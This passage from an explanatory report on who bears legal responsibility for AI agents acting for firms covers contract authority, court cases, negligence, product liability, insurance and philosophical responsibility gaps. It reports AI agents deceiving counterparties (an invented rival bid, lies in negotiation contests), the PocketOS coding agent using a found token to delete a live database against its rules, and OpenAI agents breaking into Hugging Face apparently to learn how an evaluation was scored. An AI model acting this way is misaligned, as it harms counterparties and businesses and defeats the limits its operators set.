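| Orders 2,000 tonnes after the firm told the supplier that its agent could order only 1,000 | The deal probably does not bind the firm, because the supplier had reason to think the order was a mistake | The deal does not bind the firm, because the agent had no authority |
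| Promises to buy from no one else for five years in return for a lower price | The promise probably binds the firm, because the agent did not misread anything | The promise may not bind the firm, if the supplier should have doubted that a purchasing agent could make it |
| Receives an email saying that the steel is of a lower grade, and alerts no one | The firm has received the email, but a court may have to decide whether it knew the contents | The law treats the firm as knowing the contents |

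In the case of the five-year promise, agency law would protect the firm if the promise was far outside the agent's usual role, and the supplier would generally have to prove that the agent had authority to make it. Under the tool view, the firm would have to prove that it made a mistake, which requires more than showing that the bargain was bad.

But agency law also depends on being able to sue the agent. A human buyer who signs without authority implicitly guarantees that they have it, so the supplier can claim compensation from the buyer. An AI agent has no money, so the supplier would bear a loss that the firm could have prevented by setting tighter limits. This is a good reason to prefer the tool view, at least when the supplier has acted honestly.

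Mik adds two objections to using apparent authority. If the AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible, so the doctrine may be redundant. Apparent authority also requires the outsider to perceive both an agent and a principal. Someone who buys from Amazon through a shopping bot may see only Amazon. A supplier that receives an email from the firm's account may not know that an AI agent is involved, in which case it has no belief about the agent's authority.

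The email about the lower grade raises a different problem. Agency law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the facts matter to the agent's duties. DeMott thinks this rule could simplify lawsuits over AI agents, whose workings are hard for outsiders to see. Mik is wary because the rule was made for human memory, while what a model learned in training is stored across its internal numbers and is hard to extract. Mik's objection is weaker for emails the agent has received, since the firm can search those like any other business record.

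Agency law also exists to keep agents obedient and loyal. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering addresses several of the same concerns, arguably more strongly than the law does for human agents. A human buyer can ignore a price ceiling and face the consequences later, but an ordering system with a built-in ceiling can block any order above it.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

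The best-known case about a mistaken deal between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. Neither used a language model. The dispute arose from a series of automatic steps in April 2017:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make the necessary changes to its own quoting program. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. Quoine normally did about 98% of the market-making on its exchange, so few ordinary orders were left.
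2. B2C2's program set its prices by looking at other orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.
3. Two other traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few normal orders to go by, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's.
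4. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two traders had bought by mistake.

The law of mistake depends on what the other party knew, and neither program could know anything in the ordinary sense. The majority of the judges therefore considered the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had programmed its software. They reasoned that an algorithm is bound by the parameters its programmer sets, as the law firm RPC explains in *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*.

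A mistake would matter if Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and acted to take advantage of that. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, his knowledge at any point from the programming until the contract was relevant. A programmer who discovered the fault after writing the software and let it keep trading could therefore also lose the profits.

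Boonen had chosen the fallback price so that the software would always have a price to use, even if the exchange had no orders. The majority found that he did not have the required knowledge, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Quoine also cited a notice on its website saying it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that nothing in the contract allowed this, and the exchange's terms described completed orders as irreversible.

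One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have set the trades aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. Under his test, what Boonen thought when he wrote the program would not matter.

The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself. Nobody types in the prices that a language model will accept, and a developer, a vendor and the firm often split the work of building and instructing an agent. If a court asked only what those people knew, it would seldom find that they knew of a particular mistake, and most mistaken deals would stand. Mance's test would be easier to apply to AI agents, though it would make automated trades less certain.

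UNCITRAL considered a rule for working out what a firm intends or knows when its system acts, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the firm put it into operation.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Quoine lost because it cancelled deals that programs had made. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for an answer its chatbot gave.

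In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, travelers could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

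Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

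The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, although the damages matched the discount that the chatbot had promised. The misrepresentation claim required a lack of reasonable care, but if the steel agent signs a contract, the supplier can enforce it however carefully the firm tested its agent.

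The decision fits the tool view, since the tribunal never asked whether the chatbot had authority. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little to support its defence. It relied on the terms of its tariff without supplying them, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

Newer rulings give little guidance on deals made by language-model agents. In 2026 Baker McKenzie found that few US laws and court decisions mentioned AI agents explicitly. In an early case about website access, a large online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that used customers' accounts. The court temporarily barred the agent from the site and, at that stage, rejected the argument that a user's permission to access the site automatically extends to the user's agent. The order was later suspended during an appeal. So even if a firm gives its agent authority to buy, a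 seller may be entitled to refuse to deal with the agent.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes in *Agentic AI Part II* that responsibility for AI agents is unsettled in the United States, and it expects courts to rely on existing areas of law, including agency law.

### Ten times too much steel

Suppose the steel agent and the supplier have agreed on $885 a tonne but not yet on a quantity. The supplier's order form counts in coils of 10 tonnes. The agent misreads the unit as tonnes and enters 1,000, so it orders 10,000 tonnes. The firm's ordering system also reads the unit as tonnes, calculates a total of $885,000 and lets the order through. The true total is $8.85 million.

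If the supplier often receives orders of this size and does not notice anything odd, the contract binds the firm, because the order came from the firm's own system and the agent appeared to have authority. Article 8 would not help the firm, because the supplier had no reason to know about the mistake.

US courts sometimes release a party from a contract if its mistake would have extreme consequences, even if the other side was innocent. In 2001 California's Supreme Court excused a car dealer from selling a used Jaguar for about $26,000 after a newspaper misprinted the price, which should have been about $38,000. The water-heater maker would have the best chance if it reported the mistake before the supplier had bought materials or turned away other customers. But a court could still decide that the firm accepted the risk of such a mistake by letting an agent place orders without any check.

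If the firm refuses the extra 9,000 tonnes, it would owe the supplier compensation for the supplier's loss, not the full price. Steel that costs $840 a tonne to make and sells for $885 brings a profit of $45 a tonne. If the supplier has not yet made the steel, its lost profit is about $405,000.

The firm can, however, get out of the contract if an employee of the supplier sees that the order is ten times the firm's usual quantity, guesses why and accepts it without asking. The supplier cannot profit from a mistake it knew about, and it could not have believed that the agent had authority for such an order. If the employee realised that the firm meant tonnes, a US court could even enforce the contract for 1,000 tonnes. The supplier would also have a weak case if it failed to notice the mistake but should have, for example because the firm had ordered 1,000 tonnes every year. The firm's main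 difficulty would be getting evidence of what the employee knew.

Now suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, which accepts the order within seconds. Under UETA, the two agents can form a contract without any person knowing, so the firm again needs a reason to escape it. Suppose the firm had earlier emailed the supplier a forecast of 1,000 tonnes and, before accepting the order, the supplier's agent logged that it was probably a unit error.

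- Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the firm would probably lose. Nobody at the supplier knew about the mistake or set up the agent to exploit such mistakes.
- Under Mance's approach, the firm would probably win, because a reasonable person with the forecast and the order would have seen the error.
- If the law charged the supplier with its agent's knowledge, the firm would also have a strong case, though a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of why it acted.

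A US court should release the firm from the contract. The test in US law is whether the other side had reason to know about the mistake, and the supplier had the forecast in its own records. The court would not have to decide whether software can know anything. Without the forecast or any other warning sign, the contract would stand, just as it would if a person had accepted the order in good faith.

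The two companies could avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing on rules before their agents start trading. For example, they could agree that any order above twice the forecast takes effect only when a named employee confirms it. They could also require each agent to present a signed record of its limits. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems. The European Law Institute, which is running the project with UNCITRAL, had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

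## Who pays when an AI agent acting for a firm causes harm?

The victim of a firm's AI agent will usually sue the firm, because the agent owns nothing and a court cannot order it to pay. These claims are harder to win than contract claims, since the victim normally has to prove that someone was careless, that a product was defective or that a business misled consumers. If the firm is liable, its contract with the agent's vendor tends to leave it with most of the loss, and its insurance may exclude AI. If the firm then runs out of money, the victim bears most of the loss.

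Suppose the water-heater maker has grown, and its steel agent is negotiating to buy 50,000 tonnes. The supplier offers $890 a tonne. The agent replies that another mill has bid $850. No other mill has bid, and nobody at the firm told the agent to claim one had. The supplier matches the price to keep the business, which costs it $40 a tonne, or $2 million. By the time the supplier learns the truth, the firm has turned the steel into water heaters and passed the saving on to its customers.

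In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for deceit over the same trick, inventing an offer from someone else to get a higher rent. But deceit normally requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and in the supplier's case no employee had seen the statement. The supplier therefore needs a claim that does not depend on intent.

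| Claim | Who may have to pay | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The deployer, and sometimes the vendor | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the loss |
| Vicarious liability | The deployer | Someone who works for the deployer committed a wrong in the course of that work |
| Product liability | The developer or vendor | A defect in the product caused a kind of damage that the law covers |
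| Consumer protection | Any business that deals with consumers | The business acted deceptively or unfairly |

### Careless deployment

To win a negligence claim, the supplier must show that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have. The supplier would ask for the agent's mandate and test records. If the agent had invented a bid during testing and the firm still let it message suppliers unchecked, the supplier would have good evidence of carelessness.

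In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a program that checks the agent's factual claims against the firm's records costs $5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents an expected loss of 0.008 × $2 million, or $16,000 a year, so the firm should have bought it. If the program cost $30,000 a year, the firm would not be careless for going without it, and the supplier would bear the loss.

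Nobody knows these probabilities well for a new kind of agent, and courts' expectations will change. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that care considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established.

It can also be hard to say who was careless. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to the database that they were deleted too. All this took about nine seconds.

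PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token could delete live data and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. A rental business that lost its bookings could blame PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could use it, the cloud company for the missing confirmation step, or the maker of the coding tool for how the agent behaved. The business would have to prove its case against each separately.

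The steel supplier has a further problem because it lost only money, and US courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. One exception is negligent misrepresentation, which is how Moffatt won against Air Canada. A passenger can reasonably trust what an airline says about its own fares, but a court may expect a steel company to be wary of what a buyer says about rival bids.

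### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that companies can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

AB 316 would stop the water-heater maker from arguing that it isn't responsible because its agent invented the bid on its own, but the law doesn't make the firm liable. The firm could still argue that the supplier would have cut its price anyway, that no reasonable firm would have expected the lie, or that the supplier should have asked for proof. If a court put a quarter of the fault on the supplier, the damages would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million.

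AB 316 bars a firm from arguing that the AI acted alone, but the firm can still argue that it could not have predicted what the AI would do. This foreseeability defence could bring back part of the forbidden argument. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact event. An agent in Anthropic's Project Deal made up a story about moving house, and other agents lied to suppliers in the vending-machine contests, so a firm would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen false statements in a negotiation.

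### Can a firm be liable for software as it is for staff?

An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. If a human buyer had invented the rival bid, the supplier would only have to prove what the buyer did. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the supplier would not have to find a careless decision by a manager.

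But vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the employer, and software can't commit one because it has no legal duties. DeMott views an AI agent as a tool. On that view, its messages are the firm's own, and a court would go back to asking whether the firm took enough care.

Some scholars would extend the rule anyway. In 2024 the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judge them by objective standards. A court could then compare the steel agent's message with what a reasonable human buyer would have written, and make the firm pay if the message did not meet that standard. This would stop a firm from reducing its liability by replacing a human buyer with software. The comparison gets harder when an agent does something no person could, such as running a thousand negotiations at once.

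A vendor, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. In a discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software, a court let job applicants' claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers that used it. PYMNTS reports that Workday could therefore be directly liable. That was an early ruling under employment law, so the steel supplier could not assume it would apply to its own case.

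### Defective products in the United States and Europe

Under product liability, the victim has to prove a defect but not always carelessness. A negotiating agent might be defective because its vendor didn't build in a check for invented facts or didn't warn customers about them. For design defects, though, courts in many US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the vendor was careless. The model's developer could argue that it supplied a sound component that the vendor built into a bad product.

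US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. Florida's attorney general has made a product liability claim against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. Such a claim would be of little use to the steel supplier, because product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not lost income.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and a company can be liable without fault for defects caused by its own later updates. It cannot avoid this liability to victims by contract. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. If a country misses the deadline, its existing product liability law stays in place for the time being, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

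The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover a steel supplier whose profit is smaller or a company like PocketOS whose business database is deleted. If the water-heater maker's agent ordered unsuitable valves and a heater flooded someone's flat, the owner could claim from the maker because the heater was defective.

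The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to businesses. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including those brought by companies. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The supplier would now have to rely on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

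### Consumer protection and the FTC chairman's remarks

US consumer protection law does not require proof of intent. A company acts deceptively if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC's July 2026 proposal on steered AI systems relies on this test. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

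Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban, but many state laws let consumers sue. A household could use such a law if the water-heater maker's sales agent lied about a heater's running costs. The steel supplier probably could not use one, because it is a business in a commercial negotiation.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to the idea that an AI agent is an independent actor. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that people do not treat a tool as the problem when it carries out a person's order. He added that some AI companies had blamed systems for escaping human control, but that the companies' records later showed the systems had been following instructions. He also thinks it is too early for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

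Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs these remarks, but they suggest how the agency might approach a case. The agency has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Ferguson's description would fit a firm that told its agent to get the lowest price by any means. It fits the PocketOS case less well, because that agent broke its written rules and so was not just following instructions. But the agent stayed within the access it had, which is a good reason to hold a company responsible for granting that access.

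Ferguson also doesn't want to make vendors pay for every misuse of their tools. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In his view, the seller of a tool with lawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it illegally. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. By Ferguson's reasoning, the steel agent's vendor would have a strong defence if most of its customers used the agent honestly.

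### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

Two lawsuits show how courts may divide responsibility between the companies that make agents and those that use them. In November 2025, Amazon brought one of them against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. A court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's website, but an appeals court has since thrown out the ban.

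According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant works as follows:

1. The user asks it to find a product on Amazon, and the browser on the user's own computer loads the page.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the user's browser carries them out.

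Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

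In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. The judges reasoned that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court left this ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has gone back to the district court.

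Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and unfair competition as claims still possible in such disputes. The law firm also warns that a case involving an agent that contacts websites directly from its vendor's servers might be decided differently. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of the law that includes negligence.

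The ruling shows that calling an agent a tool does not settle who was using it. Ferguson used the word to stop AI companies from blaming their software, but in the Amazon case it helped the AI company because it suggested that the customer was using the agent. If the water-heater maker's agent logs in to a supplier's website in breach of the site's terms, the supplier may well have a better claim against the water-heater maker than against the agent's vendor.

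### California's suit over a break-in

The other case, which is not commercial, tests whether a company is responsible for acts it did not plan. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

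OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, so it cannot blame a careless customer, and the court can focus on what OpenAI should have foreseen. If the court finds that a company can foresee a break-in without foreseeing its target or method, victims of commercial agents will cite the case. The steel supplier, for example, could argue that the firm should have foreseen false claims about competitors, even if it could not have predicted this one. The claims against OpenAI are so far only allegations.

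### How vendor contracts and insurance move the loss

A firm that has to compensate a victim will try to recover the money from its vendor. Most software contracts prevent it from recovering much, typically by limiting the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability while only 38% capped the customer's.

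Vendors have a reasonable argument for caps on their liability. A company that earns $150,000 a year from a customer can't afford to guarantee contracts worth tens of millions, and it doesn't control what the customer's agent negotiates. But a low cap gives the vendor less reason to prevent rare and expensive failures. Caps do not affect outsiders, since such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators", as Frankfurt Kurnit writes in an article quoted by PYMNTS.

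Insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

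General liability policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and a few wrongs such as libel. Such a policy would probably not have paid for the supplier's $2 million loss even without an AI exclusion, so the water-heater maker would need professional or specialist cover.

Some insurers now sell cover for poor performance by AI systems. Munich Re has offered it since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers claims against a firm whose AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It might not cover an agent that had always invented a few bids, because the agent's performance would not have got worse. A buyer would need to check whether the policy covers a single serious error or only a decline.

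### Who bears the supplier's $2 million?

Suppose the water-heater maker pays its vendor $150,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. The firm's only relevant insurance excludes AI. The table leaves out legal costs and assumes that the vendor broke its contract, because otherwise the vendor would owe nothing.

| Outcome | Supplier | Water-heater maker | Vendor | Insurer |
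|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier cannot prove its claim | $2 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The supplier wins, and the firm is solvent | $0 | $1.85 million | $150,000 | $0 |
| The supplier wins, but the firm is insolvent | $1.8 million | $50,000, which falls on its other creditors | $150,000 | $0 |
| As above, but the firm had a $2 million policy that covers AI | $0 | $0 | $150,000 | $1.85 million |

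If the firm is solvent, it pays the supplier $2 million and recovers $150,000 from the vendor. If it is insolvent and ordinary creditors get 10 cents for each dollar they are owed, the supplier receives $200,000 and loses the other $1.8 million. The vendor's $150,000 goes into the pool for all the firm's creditors, not directly to the supplier, and those creditors between them cover the remaining $50,000 of the $200,000.

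The supplier could sue the vendor directly, and the cap would not apply because the supplier never agreed to it. But the vendor never dealt with the supplier, and US courts are especially reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such cases. Unless the supplier could overcome that obstacle, its compensation would depend on the firm's money or insurance.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

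Under strict liability, the supplier would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that anyone was careless. The main argument for this rule is that it makes the firm pay for the harm that remains after it has taken reasonable care. In the example of the fact-checking program, a 0.2% yearly chance of a $2 million loss remains, which is an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Under negligence law, the supplier bears that loss, so the firm might use an agent that saves it only $3,000 a year. The firm would not use that agent under strict liability, because it would expect to pay more in compensation than it saved.

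In the same example, strict liability could deter a firm from using a worthwhile agent. An insurer with little experience of AI agents might charge $10,000 a year to cover an expected $4,000 in harm. A firm whose agent saves it $8,000 a year would then give the agent up, even though the saving is twice the expected harm. The FTC raised a broader concern when it set aside the Rytr order, warning that banning tools because someone might misuse them "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

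Strict liability doesn't help the victim if the firm is insolvent, so some of its supporters would also make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars. Insurers could then charge less to safer firms, such as those that build hard limits into their ordering systems. But car accidents mostly happen one at a time, whereas a fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of firms in the same week. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not a single AI mistake that led to 10,000 separate losses. If a government required cover for every agent, insurers might refuse to sell it.

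US politicians disagree about whether the law needs to change. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build". The administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under the previous president, has also called for enforcing existing laws, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

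Two proposals in Congress would go further. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard close to negligence. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

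If only the developer paid, the water-heater maker would have less reason to test its agent or limit what it can do. A developer can raise its prices to cover the claims, but it can't see how each customer has set up its agent. For commercial agents, it makes more sense to hold the deployer strictly liable, because it chooses the agent's mandate and gets the savings. The deployer could then claim against a vendor whose product was defective.

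The need for strict liability also depends on whether the victim could have protected itself. A steel supplier can ask to see the rival bid, or insist on a contractual guarantee that the buyer's statements are true. A rental business that loses its bookings because another company's agent deleted a database has far less chance to protect itself. Lawmakers could apply strict liability first to cases with victims like that, and require insurance only for agents that can cause large losses to outsiders.

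## Is there an accountability gap, and where?

A firm is usually legally responsible for what an AI agent does, so the accountability gap is narrower than some philosophers have feared. It is widest for fraud, manipulation and other offences that require knowledge or intent, because a firm's employees may have known nothing about what its agent did. Other wrongs go unpunished because nobody detects them, keeps the evidence or has enough at stake to sue.

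### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which no person deserved the blame. His reasoning has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control some of the things it does.
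3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.

The maker of an ordinary product hands control to the user along with the operating instructions. A user who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, because no user would expect that.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after the sale. Matthias imagined a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting at great cost. The building's staff didn't command this, and the manufacturer could at most prove that the lift would get better over time. The error isn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. A supervisor also can't check every decision of a machine that works too fast or has more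 information than they do.

Most business agents today do not retrain their underlying model while they work, but the second step still describes them fairly well. When the steel agent invented a rival bid, nobody at the water-heater maker knew about the message or had a chance to stop it.

The argument depends on how much people must foresee to be held responsible. Matthias thought statistics were not enough, because a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts perform almost perfectly and still be unable to say what a particular lift will do. His critics think that knowing the risk is enough.

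### Four gaps and the wish to punish someone

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems and argue that Matthias described only one of them.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody at the firm wanted or expected the invented bid |
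| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | The purchasing manager cannot tell a supplier why the agent turned it down |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A regulator sorts comments with a vendor's AI and cannot say why it discounted some |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their duty to prevent harm, and are able to | Engineers make the campaigning agent more persuasive and treat its accuracy as someone else's job |

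These gaps can also come from how people organise their work, even when the machine does not learn. Knight Capital's losses, for example, came from a fixed program and mistakes by several employees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher accepts that strict liability or insurance could compensate people who suffer harm, but he worries more that they also want to see a guilty person punished. Software cannot properly be punished. Its makers may have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the danger, and in a large team each person's share of the blame is small. Danaher argues that penalties for companies do not satisfy the public either, citing the calls after the 2008 financial crisis for individual bankers to suffer.

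If nobody deserves punishment for what an AI agent did, people may punish a scapegoat. In a firm, the obvious scapegoat is the manager whose job is to approve 200 offers a day. Danaher considers borrowing the military idea of command responsibility, under which senior managers would answer for whatever their machines did. He illustrates the danger with Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes although he was allegedly unaware of them. In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some of these gaps in responsibility are welcome.

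### The people who chose to take the risk

Someone with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold the driver responsible for taking a known risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses this example against Matthias. A firm likewise cannot predict which message its agent will send, but it can know that such agents sometimes make things up, and it chooses to use one anyway. The same work acknowledges that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

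Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a gap could arise only when everyone involved took proper care. If a self-driving vehicle hurts someone, an engineer who sent it out without trying to reduce the risks, or who wanted it to cause harm, is to blame however independently it drives. Königs thinks believers in gaps have yet to explain what the machine's autonomy excuses when everyone has been careful. He also rejects the worry about incentives to take care, because careless people can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished.

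Danaher and Königs disagree partly because they require different degrees of fault for blame. Danaher thinks people deserve retribution only if they acted with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If the water-heater maker was merely careless in testing its agent, there is a retribution gap in Danaher's sense but no responsibility gap in Königs's.

Others deny that such a gap exists. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that harm caused by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine is riskier than it morally should be.

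For commercial agents, the critics' case is stronger, because the firm knowingly takes the risk. But Königs's answer on incentives works in practice only if outsiders can find out whether the firm was careful. Being to blame for poor testing does not make a manager guilty of fraud, which is a more serious wrong.

### Can a firm be responsible when no employee is?

The simplest reply to Matthias is that the firm is to blame, because it deployed the system and profits from it. This assumes that a firm can deserve blame in its own right, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011). One of their reasons is that a group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to deploy the campaigning agent, and each would deploy it only if it is both safe enough and worth the money.

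| | Is it safe enough? | Is it worth the money? | Should we deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

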